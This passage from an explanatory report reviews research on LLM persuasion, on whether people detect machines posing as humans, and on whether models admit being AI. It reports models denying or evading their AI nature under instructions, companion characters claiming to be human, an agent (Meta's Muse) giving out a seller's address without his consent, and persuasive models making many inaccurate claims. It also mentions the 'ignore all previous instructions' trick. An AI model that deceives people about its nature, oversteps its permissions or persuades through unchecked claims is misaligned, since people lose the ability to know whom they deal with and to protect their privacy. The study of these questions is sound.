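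Both figures compare GPT-4 with the six facts to a human without them, so they combine the effect of the facts with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Dividing the odds ratio for GPT-4 with the facts (1.812) by the ratio for GPT-4 without them (1.219) gives 1.49, which means the facts raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. By the same conversion as before, GPT-4 was more persuasive with the facts than without them about 60% of the time. In the example, 34 people in 100 would cross the line after debating GPT-4 without the facts, and 44 would after debating it with them.

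A 49% rise would be a large effect, but the evidence for it is weak. The comparison used 150 debates with the facts and 150 without them. Its P value, the probability of a gap at least this big if the facts made no difference, was 0.04. That implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 117% for the rise, so the true effect could be very small.

It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the facts. Its arguments had much the same style with and without them, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that it chose different issues to raise. Human debaters given the same facts were not detectably more persuasive, but they had only a few minutes to work out how to use them. On topics where people hold strong opinions, even GPT-4 with the facts had no statistically significant advantage over humans.

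The debate format may have made personal facts about participants unusually useful. Participants argued for sides they had not chosen, so what they wrote revealed little about what they believed. In an ordinary argument, people volunteer a good deal about their views.

### A test with 77,000 people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found a much smaller effect in a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025. They had 19 LLMs talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared a control group with people whom an LLM had tried to persuade.

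The researchers tried three ways of tailoring. In the first and simplest, they gave the LLM the participant's starting opinion and their written explanation of it. In the second, they trained the LLM on past conversations that included this information and nine demographic and political facts about each person. In the third, another model used all of this information to choose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive.

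Without tailoring, a conversation with an LLM moved opinions by 8.5 points. Tailoring added an average of 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), making the conversation only about 5% more persuasive. No tailoring method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments.

| Change | Extra attitude change, in points |
|---|---|
| Tailoring to the person | 0.43 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, commercial LLMs | 0.63 |
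| Ten times more computation in the LLM's initial training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, open LLMs | 2.32 |
| A conversation instead of one 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are about the same size and differ mainly in their post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from its main body of text. An operator who rents a commercial model has little control over post-training, but can easily add an instruction to use facts and evidence. That instruction increased persuasion five times as much as the personal data did. It also worked better than every other strategy tested, including storytelling. Two techniques that psychologists have recommended did worse than telling the LLM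 to be as persuasive as it could. One of them, moral reframing, is itself a kind of tailoring, because it means arguing from the listener's own moral values. On this evidence, Dave would probably have been more persuasive if he had cited figures about the tax instead of mentioning his father.

The settings that made LLMs more persuasive mostly worked by getting them to make more checkable claims, and as the number of claims rose, a smaller share of them were accurate. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. In those conditions the LLM made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate,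 compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all conditions.

Making false claims does not seem to make an AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the errors are a by-product of producing so many claims. A covert AI therefore has less to gain from knowing someone's age and politics than from making many claims faster than she can check them, which makes the volume of claims the more pressing danger.

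### When tailoring fails or backfires

Tailoring a message to the wrong traits can make it less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments in which 658 and 642 Americans could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six cancer charities. Each participant saw one post per charity. Some posts were generic, some matched the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were deliberately mismatched. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. GPT-4.5 wrote half of each participant's posts, and people wrote the other half.

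In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus and generic posts received 11.1%, averaged over human and LLM posts, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Having GPT-4.5 write the posts instead of a person increased the share by about as much, from 10.5% to 13.3%.

Participants also rated how persuasive the posts were, from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's posts scored about the same whether they were generic (4.94) or tailored using correct information about the reader (4.93), but they scored lower when the information was wrong (4.55). Ratings of the human-written posts did not depend on tailoring.

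Obvious tailoring may also put people off. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain to judge an invented flood-barrier project. Participants read experts' advice to set money aside for the project's risks, then talked with an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued against that advice. The assistant made the same arguments to everyone, but for some people it drew analogies from their job, studies or hobbies, and told them so.

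When the assistant had a neutral tone, this tailoring made it less persuasive. People's confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less, on a scale from 0 to 100, than it did after the plain version, which used no personal data. A warm tone with praise and emojis reduced persuasion by a similar amount on its own, but an assistant that was both warm and tailored was about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither tailoring nor warmth detectably changed people's decisions. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

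The tailored answers in this experiment were about 21 words longer, and the analogies added no new argument, so padding could explain part of the loss. A covert operator also wouldn't announce the tailoring. Dave, for example, never said he had brought up home help because of the woman's old posts.

Repeated conversations may not make tailoring more effective. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version had no information about the user, another had a summary of a long survey the user had filled in, and a third had summaries of the previous days' conversations. People noticed the tailoring, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a final test.

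After the first day, users of both tailored versions were less inclined to take the advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The gap narrowed over the following days, most clearly for the version with the survey. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. But the version with memory had nothing in memory on the first day, so its result must have another cause, possibly its instructions on how to tailor advice. These chatbots were also advising people who wanted help, which is quite different from trying to change a stranger's mind.

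In an exploratory analysis, the rate at which users disclosed personal information grew faster with the chatbot that had memory than with the version that had no information about them. This result may matter more for covert AI, because tailoring might help a system collect data about people even where it does not help persuade them.

The subject of a message also affects whether tailoring works. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, had GPT-4 write messages for people with high or low levels of a personality trait and tested them on 618 people in China. The first study covered smartwatches and flu vaccination, with messages tailored to openness or conscientiousness for each. Matching the message to the reader helped in only one of the four combinations of topic and trait. For open, artistic people, GPT-4 described the watch as "a timepiece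 of art" and wrote little about what it does.

Xu and colleagues then told GPT-4 to mention the same functions in every version and vary only the style. Matching now had a significant effect in three of the four combinations, and in 16 of 18 tests in a third study with five new topics. But in 13 of those 18 tests, readers as a whole also preferred one version. For a music festival, the version for extraverts was much more popular overall. A writer can get that benefit by choosing a style that suits the subject, without knowing anything about the reader. The study had no generic messages, so it cannot separate the benefit of a matching style from the harm of a mismatched one.

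### Why the results differ

One explanation is that researchers have used the wrong data. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz raised this objection to Hackenburg and Margetts's null result with GPT-4. As Yazan and colleagues summarise it, fitting a message to someone's demographics should not help if those demographics matter little to the person, but fitting it to their personality or moral values might work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their result did not show tailoring to be useless. They had tested one model and one way of prompting it, and they expected other experiments to find some advantage.

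The objection is reasonable, but the type of data used for tailoring does not explain the pattern of results. Salvi and colleagues found one of the largest effects using six demographic facts about each person. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found one of the smallest, although their LLMs could read people's own reasons for their opinions, which should be more useful in an argument than a personality score.

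The difference between a single message and a conversation probably matters more. In a conversation, an LLM without a profile still learns about the other person from their replies, so "untailored" means only that it had no profile at the start. If the woman on the forum writes that she worries about paying for her mother's care, any competent LLM can respond to that, whether or not it has read her old posts. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation that already adapts to the person. Conversations were about 3 points more persuasive than single messages. Some of that difference may come from this adaptation, but none of these studies separated it from the other advantages of a conversation, such as time for more facts.

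A weak comparison can make tailoring look better than it is. The prompt for ChatGPT's generic advertisement for Rome asked only for a short advertisement. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier study in which Argyle and colleagues found only modest gains from tailoring over a well-written generic message. Some experiments have had no untailored version. Yazan and colleagues describe a series by Lin and colleagues in which tailoring appeared to be the most effective strategy across three experiments. A fourth experiment added a group that received untailored answers, and the difference between tailored and untailored answers was not significant.

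Many studies are also too small to measure an effect of the size that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found. Suppose that changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that a study compares two groups of n people. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

20 × √(2/n).

With 150 people per group, the standard error of the difference between groups is 2.3 points, so a difference has to exceed about 4.5 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.43 points, a study of this size will usually find no significant effect, and any significant estimate will be at least ten times too large. An 80% chance of detecting the true effect would require about 34,000 people per group.

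Salvi and colleagues used groups of 150, but they measured opinions on a different scale, so this calculation does not apply directly to their result. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) had a much smaller sample of 33 people. An LLM using both tailoring and invented statistics shifted opinions in its favour 51% of the time, compared with 32% for a fixed text written by a human. That difference also combines the effects of tailoring, invented statistics and conversation.

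For political conversations, the half-point estimate from the largest study deserves the most weight. It is precise, comes from several methods of tailoring, and falls within the wide interval around Salvi and colleagues' result. The evidence is less clear for single advertisements, where the writer cannot learn from a reply and the gain may depend on the product. But a tailored message is often no better than a good generic one, and where it is better, the operator can usually gain more by other means.

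### When the traits are guesses

Nearly all these experiments used facts that participants had reported about themselves. The 2017 Facebook experiment used predicted traits, but it tested advertisements rather than conversations. Salvi and colleagues, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested conversations but got the personal facts from questionnaires. None of the LLM experiments described here inferred traits from people's real digital traces and then used them in a live conversation, which is what Dave did. The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment came closest, since some of its replies used traits that an LLM had guessed from people's earlier posts.

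A simple calculation shows why guesses should work less well than facts. Suppose an LLM has one version of a message for people above average on some trait and another for people below average. The right version gains g points over a generic message and the wrong version loses l points. If the LLM picks the right version with probability p, the average gain is

p × g − (1 − p) × l.

GPT-4's estimates of personality from Facebook updates had a correlation of about 0.3 with people's own answers. With that accuracy, an operator choosing between two versions of a message would send the right one about 60% of the time. If the right version helps as much as the wrong one hurts, the average gain is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or a fifth, of what the operator would gain from perfect information. If the wrong version hurts more than one and a half times as much as the right one helps, the operator would do better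 with a generic message.

Caffier and colleagues' ratings suggest that wrong guesses about a reader can do more harm than right ones do good. GPT-4.5's tailored posts gained nothing when the guesses were right and were rated lower when they were wrong. But the wrongly tailored posts were usually wrong about age, sex, politics and religion at once. A real system would rarely make that many mistakes about one person, and it could use only traits that are easier to infer than personality, such as sex. If it guessed right 90% of the time, and a wrong guess lost as much as a right one gained, it would keep four-fifths of the benefit of perfect guessing.

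A conversation also lets the LLM check its guesses before relying on them. Dave could have asked the woman whether she had family nearby, and dropped the subject of home help if she had said that her mother was fit and healthy. No experiment described here has measured how often an LLM corrects a wrong guess in this way, or how much an uncorrected one reduces its persuasiveness.

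## Can people tell that they are talking to a machine?

Dave can test his guesses about the woman only while she keeps answering, and she might stop if she realised he was a machine. Most experiments on this question tell people that a machine is present and ask them to identify it. Outside the laboratory, people sometimes wonder about this unprompted, but often they have no reason to. The woman on the forum thinks she is talking to a neighbour, so it is harder for her to detect the machine than it is for participants in most of the experiments.

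### When people know there is a machine to find

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test in 1950. In its three-party form, a judge exchanges text messages with two hidden partners, a human and a machine, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the human. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably identify the human.

Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that an LLM had passed. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a longer test with a newer model. In the original experiments, 284 students and paid online participants played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. The researchers told every LLM to convince the judge that it was human, and gave some LLMs the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included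 ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

| Machine | Time limit | Games in which the judge took the machine for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
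| Llama 3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

Judges who could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person would pick it as the human half the time. They picked it 73% of the time, so they must have noticed some difference and taken it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the person. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human players might have done equally well if someone had told them to act like a slangy 19-year-old.

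The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, so the result does not show that LLMs pass for human by default. But the operator of a covert AI writes its instructions and can give it such a persona. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones said it is "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans".

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish in May 2026. It needed less help: they gave it a description of the experiment and had it write its own role instructions. They expected it to fail, since LLMs see relatively little Finnish in training and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were too unsure to count. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about a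 third to about two-thirds. The researchers also told the LLM to match the length of the human's answers, which removed a useful clue.

One contrary result comes from Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), who followed Turing's instructions more strictly in *A Rigorous Turing Test* and found that only one participant misidentified GPT-4. They conclude that claims that LLMs pass the test are premature. However, GPT-4 is an old model, and its successor GPT-4o also did badly in Jones and Bergen's test when it had no persona, so the result is weak evidence about newer models with better instructions.

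Knowing the person may not help much either. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitated one of the researchers using ten years of that researcher's messages, and tested it on 20 friends and colleagues. When the system competed against a friend who was also imitating the researcher, judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed against the real researcher, they chose the researcher in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and a larger study might well show that friends have some advantage.

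People may do better with speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified 73% of spoken dialogues correctly.

### Why the usual clues mislead

In Jones and Bergen's games, judges most often explained their verdicts by the style of the language, such as a typo, or by how smoothly the conversation went. In Segersven and Henttonen's Finnish test, judging by language was worse than guessing. It scored −0.35 on a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), where 0 is chance. The judges' favourite sign of a human was colloquial Finnish. One judge cited a missing comma and a word form like "gonna", both of which an LLM can produce on request.

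In a 2023 study of earlier models by Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman, 4,600 participants could not tell AI-written profiles for jobs, dating and lodging from human ones. They associated first-person pronouns, contractions and talk of family with human writers. By that standard, Dave's story about his father makes him seem human as well as sympathetic.

The text itself still contains useful clues to whether a machine wrote it. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which more than 3,800 people saw pairs of short written answers, one by a person and one by a GPT model, and had to pick out either the human's answer or the machine's. The study's sensitivity scores imply that people were right about 71–83% of the time with GPT-4 and 55–71% with GPT-5, depending on how the scores are converted into percentages and which answer people were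 looking for. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typos and punctuation was right 98% of the time with GPT-4 and 93% with GPT-5.

GPT-5's answers were somewhat closer to human ones than GPT-4's were, but people's accuracy fell much further than the statistical model's. With GPT-4, people could rely on length, because its answers were longer. That difference mostly disappeared with GPT-5, and people made little use of the remaining clues, such as its denser punctuation. These were single answers to questions about short stories, and a conversation gives a judge more evidence.

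Judges can also set traps. Jones and Bergen's judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, a common trick for making an LLM abandon its role. They were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences, topics that are common in LLMs' training data. Judges rarely used the successful tricks, though, and those who did may have been better at the test anyway.

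Experience with AI does not reliably help people tell a machine from a human. In Zhao and colleagues' study, frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answers but not at identifying the human's. Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of chatbot use, knowledge of LLMs or age.

### When people are free to wonder

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with "an advisor", without being told whether it was a person or an LLM. The LLM was GPT-5, instructed to argue for an answer. In a survey afterwards, 94% of the 140 people who had talked to GPT-5 said their advisor was an AI, but so did 53% of the 123 who had talked to a human. In Salvi and colleagues' study, debaters likewise usually recognised GPT-4 but did no better than chance at identifying human opponents.

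GPT-5 paused between messages for about as long as the humans did, but its median message was 237 characters long, against 56 for the humans, so it produced text far faster than most people type. The same model beat real people in the 15-minute Turing test when it had a persona. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that people easily recognise an LLM when nobody has disguised it.

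The 94% sounds reassuring until one asks what a suspicion is worth. Let b be the share of accounts on a forum that are machines, h the chance that a reader suspects a machine, and f the chance that the reader suspects a human. The chance that a suspected account really is a machine is

h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b)).

Suppose 20 of 1,000 accounts are machines, and readers are as suspicious as the participants in the adviser study. They will suspect 19 of the 20 machines, but also 519 of the 980 humans. Only 3.5% of the accounts they suspect will be machines, compared with 2% of all accounts.

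People are probably less suspicious on an ordinary forum than in an experiment. But even if readers wrongly suspected only one human in ten, 84% of the accounts they suspected would be human. Their trust would be more reliable than their suspicion in this example, because only one of the 462 accounts they did not suspect would be a machine. However, this assumes that the machines write like the undisguised GPT-5, and an operator like Dave's would disguise his machines' writing.

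The adviser study also asked its question only at the end, so it cannot show how many people had wondered during the conversation. *RealityTest* (2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed 503 British adults about such doubts in everyday life. Of these, 63% remembered being unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. The survey misses conversations in which a machine raised no doubts.

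### When there is no reason to suspect

One such conversation came to light in September 2026 because an AI agent mishandled a sale. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes how a man named Usman tried to buy a used keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. The agent, replying from the seller's account, told him the keyboard was still available, agreed on a price and sent an address in Toronto. Usman went there with his wife and daughter and wrote that he had arrived. The agent replied "yep I'm here!", but nobody came out, and he gave up after 20 minutes.

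The seller, a technology reviewer named Matt Robb, was not at home and had never heard of Usman. Muse, Meta's new personal AI agent, had written the messages sent from Robb's account. Usman told the Guardian he had believed throughout that he was talking to Robb.

According to the commentary site Chatbots Behaving Badly, Robb had let Muse answer buyers and told it to keep the conversations "short, casual, and human". He had also chosen a setting that let it act without asking each time, but he says he never agreed to let it give out his address. Meta responded that Muse usually asks for permission, Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, treats the case as a warning about the privacy risks of AI assistants. Asking for permission would have protected Robb, but Usman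 would still have thought he was writing to a person.

This is a single case, and nobody had set out to profile or deceive Usman, but it shows that a machine needs little disguise when people expect a human. The messages were too short to contain many clues, and they came from a real person's account, so checking the account's history would not have helped. On Reddit, too, University of Zurich researchers reported that users never voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments posted from the researchers' accounts.

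### Does the machine tell the truth when someone asks?

People who suspect they are talking to a machine can ask, but many don't ask directly. *RealityTest* showed 784 people from 49 countries the last message of an imagined conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. People asked directly in only 31% of the replies. In others, they asked a personal question, such as whether the other party was married, or requested a video call. People were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match.

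Some developers have rules about how their models answer when asked whether they are AI. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, its Claude models must never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely.

*RealityTest* asked 17 text models directly whether they were AI, after giving them roles such as a bank's customer service agent and no instructions on whether to admit it. The share of answers that clearly did so ranged from 8% to 92%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, while the larger Claude Opus 4.6 reached 66%. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o and 86% for GPT-5.1, and Google's models were among the lowest. Evasive answers counted as failures, as did lies, so a low score does not mean that a model usually claimed to be human. The wording of the question made more difference than the choice of model, so rephrasing the question may help someone who gets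 a vague answer.

The researchers then added the sentence "Never say you are AI" to the instructions of the text and speech models that had disclosed most often. These models then disclosed that they were AI 3% to 27% of the time. The rate for Opus 4.6 fell to below 5%, from nearly 90% when it had not been assigned a role. An evasive answer might comply with the wording of Anthropic's rule, but it doesn't tell the person who asked whether they are talking to an AI. Newer models may be less likely to follow such an instruction.

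A model told to play a human professional may not admit to being an AI, even if it has not been told to hide this. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 models with downloadable weights about their knowledge and expertise, for example how they had acquired it. With neutral instructions, the models acknowledged being an AI in more than 99% of answers. When told to play professionals such as a financial adviser or a classical musician, they did so in 36%, and some of those playing a neurosurgeon described medical training they had never had. Telling the models playing neurosurgeons to answer honestly if asked about their true nature raised their disclosure rate from 23% to 67%, whereas a general instruction to prioritise honesty hardly helped. An honest company could easily add the more specific instruction, but it would not protect people from covert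 operators, who would leave it out.

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues argue in *Disclosure By Design* (2026) that developers should build models that answer truthfully when asked whether they are human, because whoever deploys a model can remove an on-screen label. Under their proposal, a model playing a role could answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", which is about the role, but not to "Are you a human?" In their tests, though, instructions to hide the truth could almost entirely stop models from disclosing that they were AI.

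The woman on the forum would currently learn a lot if Dave admitted to being a machine, but very little if he denied it, because a real neighbour would deny it too.

Some characters on companion apps such as Character.AI readily and falsely claim to be human. In November 2026 the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked characters on several of these apps whether they were human, and published the answers as *The Ticker Tape*. One on Character.AI replied "Yes, I am", and another, playing Oscar Wilde, said it was "quite human". A character on Nastia called itself "fully flesh and blood", though another there said it was not quite human. A character playing a time traveller on Kindroid claimed to have been born human. Pi, an assistant without a fictional role, said it was an AI.

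These are single answers, not measured rates. Adults who choose such an app usually know from the app itself that they are talking to a machine. Strangers on a dating site would not have that information if someone used the same character to write to them.

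## Are people easier to persuade when they think the speaker is human?

Mistaking a machine for a human doesn't necessarily make a person easier to persuade. Comparing AI persuaders with human ones can't show whether this mistake matters, because machines and people also write differently. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations and told nobody whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The AI models moved political opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, on a scale from 0 to 100. But the models averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed, the models were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The models' advantage therefore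 seems to come from how much they write rather than from what people believe about them.

Asking people afterwards whether they thought the speaker was human doesn't settle the question either. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people who thought their opponent was an AI agreed more with that opponent, but they may have thought so because the arguments were so good.

### One model, two labels

A better experiment, like Chen and colleagues' with the immigration chatbot, gives everyone the same LLM and randomly varies only whether it is labeled as a person or an AI. Any difference in attitude change beyond chance then comes from the label. Some experiments add a control group that talks to the LLM about something unrelated, to measure how much opinions change without any argument.

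Either a human label or an AI label could plausibly make a speaker more persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) note in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* that people have tended to prefer human-written news, health messages and social media posts because they trust them more. A human may also seem to care about the listener.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) expected the AI label to be more persuasive than the human one. People resist when they feel someone is forcing a view on them, and they might feel this less with a machine. Conceding a point to a machine is also less embarrassing than conceding it to a person. And many people assume machines are objective, so an AI might look neutral on a politically divisive subject.

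### COVID-19 conspiracy theories

To test their prediction, Ballot and colleagues recruited 554 people in Britain and the United States who had negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then argued against the theory over three rounds of messages. The researchers introduced the model to some people as an AI and to others as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The control group talked to it about their experiences with the fire department.

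Compared with the control group, confidence fell by 13.8 points more under the human label and 7.9 points more under the AI label. The gap between the labels was 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2). Ballot and colleagues had publicly registered the opposite prediction in advance, so wishful analysis is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap was similar for all three human roles. On a cruder measure, 18% of people under the human label and 12% under the AI label ended with confidence below 50, but this difference was not statistically significant.

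The researchers removed 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that they were talking to a human. That was about a third of the people who would otherwise have counted in that group. The AI-label group was told the truth, so equally suspicious people stayed in it. If suspicious people are also harder to persuade, removing them from only one group would make the human label look more persuasive than it is.

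The published averages allow a rough check. Random assignment should have put a similar share of suspicious people, about 0.32, in the AI-label group, where confidence fell by 7.06 points on average. If it fell by s points among the suspicious people, then among everyone else it fell by

(7.06 − 0.32 × s) / 0.68.

Those other people are the right comparison for the human-label group, where confidence fell by 12.94 points.

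| Fall among suspicious people under the AI label (s) | Fall among everyone else under the AI label | Remaining advantage of the human label |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 points | 7.1 points | 5.9 points |
| 4 points | 8.5 points | 4.4 points |
| 0 points | 10.4 points | 2.5 points |
| −5.2 points (confidence rises) | 12.9 points | none |

Removing the doubters could therefore explain more than half of the gap. It could explain the whole gap only if talking to an AI had made suspicious people about 5 points more confident in their conspiracy theory, which seems unlikely. Ballot and colleagues found that the people they removed resembled the rest in age, education and initial belief, but not in gender, and that the gap remained after adjusting for gender. They didn't measure how easily each person is persuaded in general.

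To make the human label credible, the researchers added delays and detailed backstories, including one about training journalists to discuss complicated topics. People may be more open with a trainee than with a stranger who wants to correct them. The backstories make it harder to isolate the effect of the word "human", but they hardly weaken the argument about covert AI, because a real operator would also invent a sympathetic character.

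An LLM also rewrote the messages under both labels in a human-like tone. This kept the text comparable but made it less polite, and participants may have found blunt messages stranger from an AI than from a person.

Participants' ratings contradicted all the reasons for expecting the AI label to be more persuasive. They rated the partner labelled as an AI as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom and self-image. In a statistical breakdown, perceived neutrality accounted for about 3.9 points of the 5.9-point difference. But participants gave these ratings after the conversation, and people who have just changed their minds have a motive to call the persuader fair.

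### Experiments that found no difference

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 955 people. GPT-4o argued against either a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject, and they introduced it as either an AI or an expert. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Neither the label nor a more human-like writing style made a significant difference.

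The label was weaker than the one Ballot and colleagues used, because nobody told participants outright that the expert was human. In comments at the end, 45% of the people who had talked to the "expert" clearly took it for a human and 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell.

If a human label works only on people who believe it, these doubts would dilute its effect. A gain of 5.9 points among 45% of participants averages less than 3 points across the whole group. Judging by the precision of the other estimates in the same analysis, Boissin and colleagues could have missed an effect that small. But if everyone who voiced no suspicion thought the expert was human, the average would be about 4.6 points, which they would probably have detected.

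However, Boissin and colleagues repeated the analysis without the people who had detected the AI, much as Ballot and colleagues had removed their doubters, and still found no significant difference, so dilution is not a full explanation.

They also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of no effect, meaning that the data are that many times more probable under the simpler of two statistical models. The larger model had six extra terms, for the label, the writing style and their combinations with each other and with the type of belief. If the evidence is spread evenly across these terms, it comes to about nine to one against each, which is respectable but not overwhelming.

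Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a single AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They attributed the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or left it unlabeled. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. Support rose 1.0 point more with the human label than with the AI label (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 2.9), and the AI label did no worse than no label.

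The comparison with unlabelled messages matters most for laws that require AI labels, since human-written text would normally have no label. For an AI that pretends to be human, the relevant comparison is between the AI and human labels, and that result is less conclusive. About 92% of the people who saw a label believed it. When Gallegos and colleagues left out those who didn't, the gap in favour of the human label grew to 1.8 points and just missed statistical significance (P = 0.063). They had planned the study to detect a gap of 3 points. Older people also responded worse to the AI label than to the human one. The study therefore rules out a large benefit from posing as a human policy expert, but not a benefit of a point or two.

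Chen and colleagues' null result points the same way. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also reports that labeling a chatbot as an AI barely changed the chatbot's effect (13.1 points with the label, 12.6 without). In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers showed people the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" while a flattering chatbot took their side in a personal dispute. No one in either experiment was told that the chatbot was a person, so both tested the effect of adding a label, not of correcting a false belief.

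Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from Boissin and colleagues' result. Health matters more to people personally than, say, an old assassination, and people may have grown more wary of LLMs between the two experiments. Both explanations are plausible, but neither experiment tested them. The null results with written messages fit the first explanation, because Gallegos and colleagues deliberately picked policies on which people had weak opinions. Boissin and colleagues also mention a working paper by Goel and colleagues in which AI-written corrections of false claims persuaded people more when they were attributed to a human expert. An experiment that used the same labels for both health and less personal topics would be a better test than comparing these studies.

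### Hanging up on a machine

The participants in these experiments had agreed to hold a conversation or read a message, whereas someone who answers a sales call can hang up. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 people to receive highly structured sales calls from either human workers or a chatbot. The people called were customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. When the chatbot did not identify itself, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by 79.7%.

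Disclosure cut the share of customers who bought to about a fifth of its usual level. This drop is far larger than any effect of AI labels on opinions, but it may not measure persuasion, because customers who hang up early also reduce the share who buy. If half the customers had hung up at once, the rest would have bought at about 40% of the usual rate.

Luo and colleagues report that their result holds after accounting for hang-ups, so people leaving at once cannot be the whole explanation. But disclosure also made calls much shorter. Customers were curt with the chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020) adds that they were readily rude to it. Disclosing later in the conversation reduced the loss, so much of it probably came from customers being unwilling to listen, rather than hearing the whole pitch and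 remaining unconvinced.

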